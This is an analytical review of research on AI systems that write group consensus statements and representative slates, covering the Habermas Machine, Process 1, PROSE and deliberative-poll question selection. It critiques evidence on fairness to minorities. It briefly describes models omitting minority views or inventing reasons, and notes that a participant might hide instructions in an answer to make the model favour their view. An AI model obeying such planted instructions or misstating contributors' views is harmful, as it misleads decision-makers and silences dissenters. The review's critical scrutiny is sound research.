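This test is better at detecting an effect of repetition than an effect of pressure. A dissenter might feel that the matter was closed after seeing just one statement that the group had voted for, and every group saw at least one. The test also uses the same rough measure of position, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. The estimate was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, so a modest effect remains possible.

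Another result could support either persuasion or accommodation. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions depended on the other members' initial positions. The researchers infer that a good statement of common ground allowed people to change their perspective. The reverse is also possible, since someone already moving towards the group would find its statement easier to endorse.

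Tessler and Bakker discussed the work at a public event in February 2025. José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helps people reach agreement by reasoning or only refines existing common ground. According to the GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report on the event, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative". A dissenter can object to the text but can't ask the other members why they think as they do. Tessler and Bakker also acknowledged that the system could favour majority opinions, which would be hard to detect if nobody could inspect how it ranks statements.

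### A citizens' assembly of 200 people

Most participants in the other experiments came from a crowdsourcing website. For the virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit with experience of running such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Members of a citizens' assembly normally hear from experts first, but these participants did not.

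Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as before, and they again preferred the revised versions and ended up less divided within their groups. Because all the groups had the same questions, Tessler and colleagues could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
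|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero by 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The analysis was exploratory, and the evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on rejoining the European Union did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The GovLab reports that Tessler said at the 2025 event that the shifts were small and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

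Views held by a minority of participants sometimes gained support. Fewer than half of the participants supported easier asylum at the start, but more than half did at the end, and the same was true of more national pride. This doesn't show that dissenters won over their groups, because people who favoured easier asylum may have been the majority in some groups of five.

Separate groups could also move in the same direction because the language model leans that way. The researchers found no reliable link between the share of statements that leaned towards a position and the number of people who moved towards it. But the estimated link was positive, so this is weak evidence that the model's leanings had no effect.

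### Did the minority endorse the statements?

None of these results shows how minority members rated the statements. In the *Science* article, Tessler and colleagues report endorsement for whole groups. They refer readers to a supplement for further analyses of compromise and fairness but quote no endorsement figures for minority members from it.

The data needed to answer the question are public. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the records of the citizens' assembly, which include each participant's rating of each statement and their position on the issue before and after discussion. A researcher could take the rounds that began divided, identify the participants on the smaller side, and compare how strongly they and the other participants agreed with the winning statement.

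The public files don't identify the winning statements, so Dong and colleagues used the statement with the best average rank, which won't always be the one the Schulze rule chose. They also had to match the position ratings to rounds by participant and question. They cut stray text from the end of 29 statements. One, about prisons, ended with supposed comments from participants, including a claim that nobody had strongly disagreed with the majority.

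Dong and colleagues tested whether ambiguous statements attract wider agreement. To measure ambiguity, they had language models invent 60 policies for each question and play 30 people with different interests. Each simulated person judged whether a statement would allow or rule out each policy. The researchers rated a statement as more ambiguous when these judgements conflicted more. They then examined participants' ratings in the 203 of the 307 rounds that began with people on both sides.

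When statements were more ambiguous, fewer participants strongly agreed, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little. This counts against the suspicion that the machine wins dissenters over with vague wording, because if it did, disagreement should have fallen clearly as the statements became vaguer.

Dong and colleagues conclude that ambiguity dampens supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents. But they pooled the ratings of everyone in a round, so their results don't show which side became less enthusiastic. They also note that the relationship is only a correlation. The ambiguity scores depend on simulated people, and when the researchers compared such scores with human judgements of 20 university speech policies, the rank correlation was 0.48.

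Neither the *Science* article nor this reanalysis reports endorsement separately for the minority. Tessler and colleagues instead cite minority weight as evidence that the machine avoids a "tyranny of the majority", but a statement can move towards dissenters' views without the dissenters endorsing it.

Some researchers have reported results for the minority separately in related settings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions rather than consensus statements. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. For every model, the summaries scored lower on how well they represented the people who answered yes, a gap that an overall average would have hidden.

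*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior member who held the minority view. In one version, an AI system posted its own counterarguments, and the junior members felt less marginalised and more satisfied, apparently because they were no longer alone in disagreeing.

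In the other version, junior members sent their views privately to the system, which paraphrased them and mixed in its own arguments to hide who had written them. Junior members participated more, but they were less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up. The senior members discounted the messages because a machine had written them, so the junior members felt ignored even though the system had passed their views on. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments have no such ranks, and its statements represent the whole group, so dissenters there may react differently.

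## Surveys testing whether slates represent people

The published Habermas Machine results do not include how dissenters rated the final text. Slate researchers can ask people the simpler question of whether any statement on the slate captures their own view. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents this question about five statements on abortion that their system had written from the opinions of 100 other people.

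### Two samples and five statements

Fish and colleagues recruited 110 people for each sample through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. They removed six people from the sample that supplied opinions and seven from the sample that rated the slate because they seemed to have used a language model or made almost no effort. One answer contained a notice that its writer had reached the free limit for GPT-4o. A team member who couldn't see the answers then chose 100 people from each sample to match the US population by gender and by 2020 presidential vote, including non-voters. The participants were younger than the US population.

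Three of the five statements support legal abortion. One leaves the decision to a woman and her doctor, without political interference. Another calls abortion essential healthcare that everyone should be able to get, and the third stresses privacy and freedom from other people's judgement. These three are so similar that raters tended to score them alike. The statement against abortion says human life is sacred from conception and allows exceptions only in specific circumstances. The remaining statement falls between these positions and accepts abortion in a few hard cases.

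Three statements out of five is close to the balance of US opinion, since 63% of respondents in a 2024 Pew Research Center poll wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. Fish and colleagues also compared the slate with the opinions of the people it was based on, by checking which of five example statements each person had rated highest.

| Example statement | People who rated it highest | Nearest match on the slate |
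|---|---|---|
| A personal decision between a woman and her doctor | 32.5 | The three statements for legal abortion |
| Legal and accessible, because women have the right to decide | 27.2 | The three statements for legal abortion |
| Only in cases such as rape, incest or danger to life | 17.0 | The statement in between |
| Illegal, because it takes a human life | 15.0 | The statement against |
| Allowed in the first trimester, restricted afterwards | 8.3 | None |

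The fractions come from ties, because someone who gave two statements their top score counts as half a person for each. The two groups in favour of legal abortion add up to 59.7 people, close to the 60 that three statements out of five should represent.

### How the ratings became a score

Each rater read ten statements, five from the slate and five from a simpler baseline slate. They rated how well each one captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") through 3 ("well") to 6 ("exceptionally"). A 6 was a demanding mark because the instructions described an ideal summary as one that would capture all of the rater's thoughts and feelings on abortion, include their reasons, and be concrete and actionable.

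The researchers then divided the raters among the five statements, 20 to each, in whatever way made the mean rating highest. Here is how that works with four people and two statements:

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dina | 6 | 2 |
| Ed | 6 | 5 |
| Fay | 5 | 1 |
| Gus | 1 | 6 |

Dina, Ed and Fay all prefer X, but only two of them can be assigned to it. Ed loses one point by moving to Y, while Dina or Fay would lose four, so Ed moves and the mean is 5.5. Because of the limit, a slate can't score well just because it contains one popular statement.

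The abortion slate had a mean of 5.31 by this method, and 84 people rated their statement "excellently" or "exceptionally".

| | Slate from Process 1 | Baseline slate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| "Well" or "very well" (3 or 4) | 15 | 19 |
| Less than "well" (0 to 2) | 1 | 3 |

Fish and colleagues contrast the 5.31 with 2.74, the mean of all the ratings in the survey, but the baseline slate is a much better comparison because matching would produce a large gap even for a mediocre slate. In the four-person example, the mean of all eight ratings is 4 and the mean after matching is 5.5, although the statements are the same. On a topic as divisive as abortion, almost any slate with both sides on it should gain a lot from matching.

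### What the extra machinery bought

To make the baseline slate, the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's complete survey answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements, without using clustering, predicted ratings or successive rounds. The more elaborate slate scored 0.16 points higher, with six more people in the top two levels and two fewer below "well". At every level of the scale, at least as many people rated their statement at that level or higher with the more elaborate slate as with the baseline.

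With 100 raters, a difference of six people could be luck. Because the same people rated both slates, the strength of the evidence depends on how many individuals did better under each one, which the totals don't show. If six people reached the top two levels only with the elaborate slate and nobody did so only with the baseline, tossing a coin for each of those six would give a split that uneven about 3% of the time. The totals would be the same if thirteen people did better with the elaborate slate and seven with the baseline, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time.

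The study compared only one slate from each method, so more raters wouldn't fully settle how the methods compare. A language model can write different text each time it runs, and a second pair of slates might have reversed the result.

The baseline prompt also set GPT-4o a different task, asking for "five different beliefs", each worded so that as many people as possible would agree, without mentioning proportions. A model that follows this instruction has to avoid writing the most popular view three times. The baseline slate has two statements for legal abortion, one for restrictions after the first or second trimester, one for a ban with exceptions and one for a ban in all cases. A single prompt that asked for statements in proportion to their support might have closed some of the gap with almost no extra computation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from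 the more elaborate procedure and how much came from aiming at proportionality.

What a single prompt can't offer, even on paper, is the guarantee that Process 1 has with perfect queries.

### Searching for a group with a valid complaint

Under BJR, a slate of five statements for 100 people fails if some group of 20 would all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level, and all rate their own match below that level. Nobody can test every possible statement, but people's ratings of their own matches are enough to rule out most complaints. Only 16 people rated their match below 5, so no group of 20 could have a valid complaint at level 5 or lower.

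That leaves level 6. Forty-six people rated their match below "exceptionally", and a violation would require 20 of them to rate the same alternative statement "exceptionally". The baseline slate's ratings leave more room for a violation, since 22 people rated their match below 5.

Fish and colleagues searched for complaints by testing each slate against the other's five statements. For each rival statement, they looked for the largest group whose members all rated it at or above some level and rated their own match below that level. The largest such group was five people for the Process 1 slate and nine for the baseline, both at level 6 and far short of 20. They also counted how many people preferred each rival statement to their match. The highest count was six for the Process 1 slate and twelve for the baseline.

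These results favour the Process 1 slate, but they are only suggestive. The search covered five alternatives per slate, while BJR covers every statement anyone could write. Some untested wording might appeal to 20 of those 46 people. The two slates were also tested against different alternatives, and the baseline slate's test may have been harder because the nine people dissatisfied with it preferred a statement from a system designed to find widely liked text. The final vote that Fish and colleagues recommend for important decisions would test a slate against far more alternatives.

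### The five people who wanted a complete ban

All five members of the largest dissatisfied group gave the top rating to the baseline statement that would make abortion illegal in all cases. That statement calls abortion morally wrong and recommends adoption and support for pregnant women instead. The nearest statement on the Process 1 slate would allow abortion in specific circumstances, which someone who rejects all exceptions might see as conceding the main point.

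The five may not have been very dissatisfied. Only one person in the sample rated their match below "well", so at least four of the five rated theirs "well" or better. They preferred another statement, but there were too few of them to claim it.

Five people out of 100 would need a slate of at least twenty statements before BJR gave them a claim. The eight or so people in the other sample who preferred a first-trimester limit would need thirteen. Neither view got a statement on the slate of five, and the method worked as intended in leaving them out. (With a sample this small, the share of the population that five people stand for could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.)

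The baseline slate included both of these views. It was less proportional but showed readers a wider range of positions. The Process 1 slate used three of its five places for much the same opinion, which shows how common that opinion is but leaves less room for smaller groups. Designers could instead print the opinion once, with the share of people who hold it, and give the other two places to smaller groups, but the slate would then no longer satisfy BJR's requirement that each statement serve an equal number of people.

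### A good match on a slate people may reject

The score counts only one of the five ratings each person gave the slate. The twenty people matched to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three statements in favour of it. A person can therefore count as "exceptionally" represented by a slate even if they reject three of its five statements.

A slate isn't meant to win everyone's agreement, so 84 out of 100 is not an approval rating for it. The researchers didn't ask whether the five statements together gave a fair picture of public opinion, or whether people would accept them as the basis for a decision.

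The matching also used ratings people had already given, whereas Process 1 relies on predictions and can assign someone to the wrong statement. The people Process 1 assigned never rated the slate. The study is therefore evidence that the slate suits the US public, or at least people who take surveys on Prolific, but only indirect evidence that it suits the people who wrote the opinions.

The study has one advantage over the *Science* article on the Habermas Machine in its evidence about minorities. Fish and colleagues publish the ratings for each group of twenty separately, and all five groups, including the one matched to the statement against abortion, rated their own statement higher than the others. The high average therefore doesn't hide a large minority that likes none of the statements.

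### The 2023 study of chatbot personalisation

The first test of this kind covered a less divisive topic, how far chatbots should adapt their answers to each user. Fish and colleagues ran the surveys on 1 and 2 November 2023, with support from an OpenAI grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. They recruited 100 US residents, this time balanced by age, gender and race. Participants read some background, judged three example scenarios, wrote answers to four questions and rated six example statements. From their responses, a system built on GPT-4 produced five statements, each with a rule for chatbots, a reason for it and an example. The main concerns were privacy and data security, user control and truthfulness.

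A new sample of 100 people rated the slate, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 75 said their matched statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and another 18 said "mostly".

That higher total isn't comparable to the 84 in the abortion study, because the 2023 scale had five levels instead of seven and "mostly" is an easier standard to meet than "excellently". The researchers gave the abortion study's scale more positive levels so that people would distinguish statements they broadly agreed with from statements that matched their views in detail. The 2023 raters also saw only the five statements on the slate, so nobody knows how a single prompt would have done.

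Of the seven people who felt less well represented, four didn't trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe. Three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks to privacy, and at least three doubted that chatbots could identify the truth. Their reasons varied, and no single statement would have satisfied all of them. Seven people are too few for a BJR complaint at the "mostly" level, but a complaint at the "perfectly" level was still possible because 25 people had not chosen that rating.

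Fish and colleagues also used the 2023 data to test the step that groups similar people before the model writes. They drew 40 participants at random and looked for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among them was as high as possible. GPT-4 wrote one statement for all 40 people, one for five random people, one for six people with similar views and one for a single person. Over 50 repetitions, the statements for similar people were the most dependable and were rarely unpopular. But they were the best of the four in only about a third of the runs, and choosing the best statement from all four sources worked better than relying on any one source.

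This supports the later design, which also generates drafts for several kinds of group. But the ratings in this test were GPT-4's predictions. The 8,000 predictions needed cost about $500, which kept the researchers from trying more variations.

### From surveys to deliberative polls

Later work on slates has relied more on automatic scoring. To evaluate PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues prompted a language model to summarise a person's opinion, list what a statement left out or contradicted, and rate from 1 to 6 how well the statement captured the opinion. This method can score many more slates than surveys can, but the results depend on how well the model judges people's views.

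The theory has come closer to practical use in deliberative polls, where a representative sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups, questions a panel of experts, and completes a survey before and after. Hundreds of people may propose questions, but the panel has time for only 5 to 15. The chosen questions also form a slate, and whoever selects them may leave out a minority's concern.

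*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 such slates from three polls, on AI chatbots, AI agents and reforms to US democracy. It used justified representation, the older axiom that lets any number of people share one item. Its score divides the size of the largest neglected group by the size at which a group deserves a question. A score of 1 or more means the slate fails.

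| Who or what chose the questions | Range of scores | Sessions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from participants' questions (average) | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Human moderator | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 slates | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0.28 to 0.58 | None |
| Optimisation program choosing from participants' questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | None |

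The worst slate chosen by a moderator came from a session with 293 participants and 11 questions. Under the axiom, a group of about 27 people was large enough to deserve a question, but this slate left out a group of roughly 60. Moderators were not trying to satisfy the axiom and may have had other good reasons for their choices.

De and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's slates consistently outperform the human ones, but the average GPT-4o slate scored worse than the moderator's in two of the 12 sessions. Taking the best of 100 slates avoids these lower results, but the slates are then selected by the same score used to measure success.

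The optimisation program, which only selected from participants' questions, matched or beat GPT-4o's best slate in nine of the 12 sessions, including all four of the larger ones. At least for questions, participants had already written most of what a representative slate needed. People can also recognise their own words in a slate selected this way, which may make them trust it more. However, finding the best selection from hundreds of questions may take too long during a live event.

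Participants didn't rate any of these slates. De and colleagues assumed that people would value a question more if its text embedding was closer to that of the question they had proposed. Blair and colleagues found that similarly worded statements can have similar embeddings even when they express different opinions. That may matter less for questions, which often name a topic without taking a side, but someone can still care about a question they didn't think to ask.

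The audit was also retrospective, so the experts in those sessions answered only the moderators' questions. De and colleagues have since added their tools to the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which had more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that organisers can now put summary questions to the expert panel within minutes after the small groups finish.

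*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies justified representation to existing online comments about campus protests. A platform might normally rank comments by civility or by their appeal across political divides. Requiring the ranking to satisfy justified representation as well made the top comments significantly more representative without lowering the other measures of quality. As with the optimisation program, people wrote all the text, so the method couldn't misstate a view, although it could leave one out.

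## Does the generated text match what people said?

A language model that writes new text can misstate a view as well as leave it out. This can be checked in three ways. Outside readers can compare the text with the opinions it is based on. If a model predicts how people would rate a text, researchers can compare its predictions with real ratings. The people who gave the opinions can also read the text and say whether it states their views correctly.

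No system has passed all three tests.

| | Habermas Machine | Abortion slate (Process 1) | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers compare text and opinions | Clearer than human mediators' statements, with no reliable difference in fairness as a summary | No test reported | No test reported |
| Predicted ratings against real ones | No accuracy figure in the *Science* article | Good results on five example statements | Good results on a fairly easy test with 51 people |
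| Contributors judge the text | They rated their agreement with it, not its accuracy | They never saw it | They never saw it |

### What outside readers thought of the group statements

In the experiment with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues also recruited 155 outside raters, who judged both the machine's and the mediators' statements on nine qualities. Five raters scored each statement.

| Machine's statements compared with mediators' | Difference |
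|---|---|
| Clearer and more informative | Yes (P = 0.001) |
| Less illogical | Yes (P = 0.022) |
| Less like the writer's own opinion | Yes (P = 0.028) |
| Better at capturing the majority's view | Yes (P = 0.037) |
| Fairer as a summary of the opinions | Not reliable |
| More likely to include the minority's view | Not reliable |
| Less polarising | Not reliable |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Nine comparisons have a good chance of producing a P value below 0.05 by luck. A strict correction for this would require a value below about 0.006, and only the result for clarity and information meets that threshold. The evidence that the machine captures the majority's view better is therefore fairly weak.

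The rows on fair summary and the minority's view are the most relevant to fidelity. The lack of a reliable difference between the machine and the mediators doesn't prove that they did equally well, and it doesn't show how well either did. Both could have left out the minority's view most of the time. The mediators were also amateurs, so matching them would be a modest achievement.

The one-page summary printed with the *Science* article states that external judges gave the machine's statements higher ratings for "perceived fairness", although the results section reports no reliable difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions. The claim may refer to the finding that the machine's statements looked less like one person's opinion. Sharoff (2026) repeats the claim without qualification in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a handbook chapter on AI and deliberation.

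This experiment had no critique stage, so the outside raters judged only first drafts. Revised statements might represent the minority's view better, because dissenters would have had a chance to object. They might also be worse summaries if the model wrote them to settle objections.

### Why a statement in the right range can still be wrong

On the line used to estimate minority weight, 96% of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. One more opinion drawn at random from the same population as a group of five would fall within that group's range only about 67% of the time. The machine's statements therefore tend to be closer to the middle than another person's opinion would be.

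However, the line records only stance. Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their courtyard to cars. The supporters complain about noise at night, and one opponent needs a parking space near her door because she can't walk far. A model writes that the group would close most of the courtyard, with some exceptions, because exhaust fumes harm children. Nobody mentioned fumes, and the statement doesn't specify the one exception that mattered, the parking space. It still takes a middle position, and correcting both faults would hardly change its place on the line.

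Similarly, in the session on compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed government investment in turnout, which none of the five members had suggested. A statement can contain an invented policy like this and still fall within the range. To find invented reasons, somebody has to check each claim in the statement against the opinions.

Tessler and colleagues also tested for slant in the citizens' assembly by checking whether groups moved towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned that way. The estimated link was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07 (P = 0.152), so the plausible range runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. From this test and a similar one for the majority's side, they conclude that the statements were not politically slanted. But the tests measure whether slanted statements changed people's minds, not whether the statements were slanted. If the model leaned equally far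 in one direction in every group, the tests would miss it because they rely on differences between groups. A more direct test would label the two sides of each question as left or right, then count how often the statements fell to the left of the group's median. "Agree" can't stand in for either label, because agreeing to admit more asylum seekers and agreeing to encourage national pride usually point in opposite political directions.

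### How accurately the models predict ratings

Both approaches use predicted preferences to choose which text people see. The *Science* article doesn't report how often the Habermas Machine's reward model predicts preferences correctly, and refers readers to the supplement for details. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro shows only that the reward model did better than one alternative.

The missing figure matters because mispredicting a few individual votes can change the result. Suppose the model correctly predicts which of two statements a person prefers 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a group of five splits four to one, the simulated vote picks the wrong statement about 15% of the time. If it splits three to two, this rises to about 35%. Random errors like these would sometimes help the minority by chance. If the model were worse at predicting unusual opinions, most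 of the errors would be in the votes of people who hold them.

Fish and colleagues tested the accuracy of their discriminative query. They hid each person's five ratings of the example statements one at a time and asked GPT-4o to predict the hidden rating from the rest of the survey. Over all 500 predictions, the mean error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

Process 1 depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact size, so the researchers also checked whether the predictions put pairs of ratings in the right order. Each pair had two different real ratings, such as one person's 5 for one statement and another person's 2 for a different one. The predictions were right 86.7% of the time, counting ties as half right, compared with 50% for guessing. Most mistakes involved ratings only one step apart.

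A model could score well here just by knowing which statements are popular, or which people give high marks. To rule this out, the researchers separately measured accuracy when two people rated the same statement (83.3%) and when one person rated two statements (87.4%). The 83.3% figure matters most for assigning people to a statement, because Process 1 does this by comparing different people's predicted ratings of it.

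These are good results, but the test was easier than the real task in two ways. The five examples expressed clearly different positions on abortion, while Process 1 often has to choose between similar drafts. Process 1 also picks the draft with the highest predicted ratings, which tends to favour drafts the model has overrated. The average error for the chosen statements could therefore be larger than 0.93, and their predicted ratings are probably too high.

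The predictor also had a lot of text to work from, since participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each, including their reasons for the example ratings. For PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues wanted a predictor that needed much less. They tested it on the Bowling Green consultation, where people had voted comments up or down. From 2,031 users, they took the 51 who had voted up at least five of other people's comments and voted down at least five, and sampled five of each per user. For 84% of these users, the average predicted score was higher for the comments they had voted up.

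This test is easy because it averages five votes on each side, so errors on individual comments partly cancel out. Under simple assumptions, ordering the averages correctly for 84% of people corresponds to ordering a single pair of comments correctly about 67% of the time. This rough conversion suggests that predictions from short comments are much less reliable than predictions from a long survey.

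Boehmer and colleagues scored the finished slates with a second predictor, which also got 84% of the users right. Both predictors were right about 39 of the 51 users, and each was right about four others that the other got wrong. Both got the preferences of the remaining four backwards. A slate could easily match such a person to a statement they oppose, and the predictor that scores the slate wouldn't detect the mistake.

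The drug reviews allow another check, because each reviewer also gave the drug a score from 1 to 10 that PROSE was not given. Reviewers matched to the same statement usually had similar scores, so PROSE had grouped them sensibly from their text. But PROSE sometimes grouped reviewers who gave middling scores with those who gave extreme ones, so a person with mixed feelings could count as a supporter of a statement that calls the drug a nightmare.

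Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. Sharoff describes ADDI, an EU-funded project that tested how well six language models predicted people's policy choices. All six did better than assuming that everyone follows their preferred party, but they were more accurate for people who were liberal, college-educated or young. If the predictors used to build slates have the same weakness, older and less educated participants would more often get the wrong statement. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must still study and counteract the effects of bias against particular people and viewpoints before anyone uses their process for important decisions.

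### Generated statements against people's own

Fish and colleagues also tested the quality of GPT-4o's statements. They drew 1,000 random groups of four from the 100 participants. Each participant had summed up their own position in three sentences, so every group had four human statements. GPT-4o wrote new statements for each group, and the researchers used the discriminative query to predict how all four members would rate each human and generated statement.

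| Comparison | Generated text wins | If it were no better than the members' statements |
|---|---|---|
| One generated statement against one by another member, judged by one person | 74.5% | 50% |
| One generated statement against all four members', by lowest rating | 61.1% | 20% |
| Best of four generated statements against all four members', by lowest rating | 79.0% | 50% |

The comparisons by lowest rating are closest to the writing prompt's goal of satisfying the least satisfied member. Some of the rise from 61.1% to 79.0% with several drafts comes from having more attempts. By luck alone, a single draft would beat four human statements one time in five, and at least one of four drafts would do so half the time.

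In another comparison, the average rating of three generated statements was higher than the average of three statements by other members 87.2% of the time. Bakker and colleagues reported 78% for a similar test in 2022, but Fish and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. The most important difference is that people gave the ratings in the 2022 test, while GPT-4o predicted every rating in the newer one. GPT-4o also wrote the generated statements, so any bias toward its own style could have raised their scores.

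Another test imitated the second round of Process 1, when 80 people remain and the next statement has to suit 20 of them. In each of 50 runs, the researchers drew 80 participants at random, chose clusters of ten similar people, and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster. In about half the runs, a single statement was enough to get a nearly perfect predicted rating from at least 20 people. Some single statements did poorly, but the best of several almost always did well.

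This supports the use of several drafts. But the 100 people who wrote the opinions never rated any statement that GPT-4o wrote based on those opinions, in these tests or on the final slate. GPT-4o could have replaced an unusual reason with a more common one, and the fresh sample that rated the slate might have preferred the result.

### When a statement is too vague to be wrong

A faithful text has to avoid false claims and keep the points that matter. A vague statement can be accurate and still omit those points. For example, "The courtyard should be a nicer place" misstates nobody's view, so a dissenter would find nothing to correct, but it leaves out the vegetables, the bicycle racks and everything else the thirty households wrote about.

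A single statement risks leaving out things people said because it needs approval from people who disagree, and the easiest way to get that approval is to drop the points they disagree on. Clustering people into groups reduces this risk for a slate of statements, but each statement still has to satisfy the least happy member of some group.

The tests with groups of four may even reward vagueness. About 60 of the 100 participants preferred an example statement in favour of legal abortion. At that ratio, roughly 85% of random groups of four would include someone from each side. A text that avoids the question of legality could easily have the highest minimum rating in such a group. The high win rates therefore don't show that the generated statements described anyone's opinion well.

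The evidence is more encouraging for the Habermas Machine. The outside raters found its statements more informative than the mediators', which is evidence against the idea that it succeeds by saying very little. Its statements were about a fifth longer, though, and the article mentions adjusting for length only in the participants' ratings, not the outside raters'. Dong and colleagues' reanalysis of the citizens' assembly also found that more ambiguous statements received less strong agreement, so vague wording wasn't a reliable way to please the groups.

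Besides penalising vague statements in PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues evaluated the finished slates on a scale that accounts for missing details. A 3 means a statement captures a majority of the details of a person's opinion and reasoning, with some omissions or contradictions. A 4 means it captures about two-thirds, with few contradictions. PROSE averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 across the four sets of opinions, and the simpler methods averaged between 2.54 and 3.28. GPT-4o gave all of these scores, so they are the model's estimates of how faithful its own text is.

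A word limit can remove a lot of detail. A reader of the birth-control slates learns roughly how many people liked the drug but very little about why. One PROSE statement is the single word "Disappointing." Another says that the pill works well after the initial side effects settle down, without naming any of them.

Removing the word limit creates a different problem, because a statement may then describe an experience that nobody had. For comparison, the researchers ran a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length. One lists cramps, constant bleeding, headaches, depression, acne, weight gain and hair loss, all in one person's voice. It is specific and probably includes something from everyone in the group. Each complaint may come from a real review, but perhaps no single reviewer had all of them.

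### Independent tests of model-written summaries

Most of the tests so far come from the researchers who built the systems. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* offers a larger independent test of a related task, summarising many opinions for policymakers. The researchers wrote ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and collected opinions on each from 300 people in the United States, for a total of 3,000 opinions.

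Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, summarised sets of these opinions. The sets varied in size, and each model summarised each set three times, for a total of 750 summaries. Six people from a new group of 4,500 then judged each summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion so that they could compare it with the summary. They rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. They also compared it with a second summary on the same question.

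As in the abortion study, the people who judged the text had not contributed opinions to it, so a low rating for representation could mean that the summary left out a view or that nobody in the set had expressed it. The second explanation is more likely for rare opinions and small sets.

The study also tested whether language models could replace the human judges, giving them the same opinions, summaries and instructions. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. For representation, the larger models reached about 0.30 to 0.35. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because only one person gave each rating and people rate inconsistently. Even so, these results weaken any claim about fidelity that depends on a model's scores, including the scores for PROSE and Habermolt.

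To get a better judge, the researchers trained a small language model on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. It reached a correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same test. It also took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the other models took more than eight.

They used this judge to compare summaries by 18 models and found that the models consistently under-represented minority views. The order in which a model read the opinions also affected its summaries. The trained judge is better than the alternatives but only moderately accurate for individual people. When it ranked the five original models by how well they represented opinions, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.60. A random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six, so the judge is not a dependable guide to which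 model represents people best. The finding about minority views is more secure because it doesn't depend on small differences between models.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) instead uses debates in which the speakers are known. It extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker, then measures whether the summary includes that person's contribution and whether it credits them with something they didn't say. The aim is to check that models don't favour speakers because of their party, their language or when they spoke. When they spoke could matter because language models are known to use long texts unevenly, often neglecting the middle.

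This method separates omission from misattribution, so it could find faults that don't show up in overall ratings. Researchers would have to adapt the method, because group statements and slates don't name individuals. For a slate, they could compare each statement with the opinions of the people matched to it, then count the points it leaves out and the points it includes that none of them made.

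Sharoff suggests that models may also misread or overlook comments written in an informal style, because models often learn to summarise from news articles and official reports. If a city council used such a model to summarise comments on a building plan, the summary could favour residents who write like officials. This is an argument rather than a test result, but a council could check it by having people write the same opinions in formal and informal language, then comparing the summaries.

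### Letting participants vote on the slate

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a final vote, under the motto "trust, but verify", in which participants vote on the slate alongside statements they wrote themselves. This vote doesn't depend on the model being right. In the abortion survey, the three-sentence summaries could have served as the rival statements.

The organisers then look for a violation of BJR, which here means a large enough group with a valid complaint in favour of some participant's statement. If there is no such group, they adopt the slate. Otherwise, they can rerun the process or choose a new slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the statements people voted on.

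This could catch a mistake in the courtyard example. With thirty households and a slate of five statements, six households are enough for a complaint. Suppose all six cyclists asked for covered racks, but the model wrote only that there should be somewhere to leave bicycles. All six rate every statement on the slate at 3 or lower, but they rate one cyclist's own statement, which mentions the roof, at 5. The slate fails, even though the model had predicted that they would like it.

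Because real votes decide the outcome, the check works whatever caused the mistake, even if a participant hid instructions in their answer to make the model favour their view. Fish and colleagues argue that with this safeguard, the process does no worse than an ordinary vote on participants' statements, however badly the model behaves.

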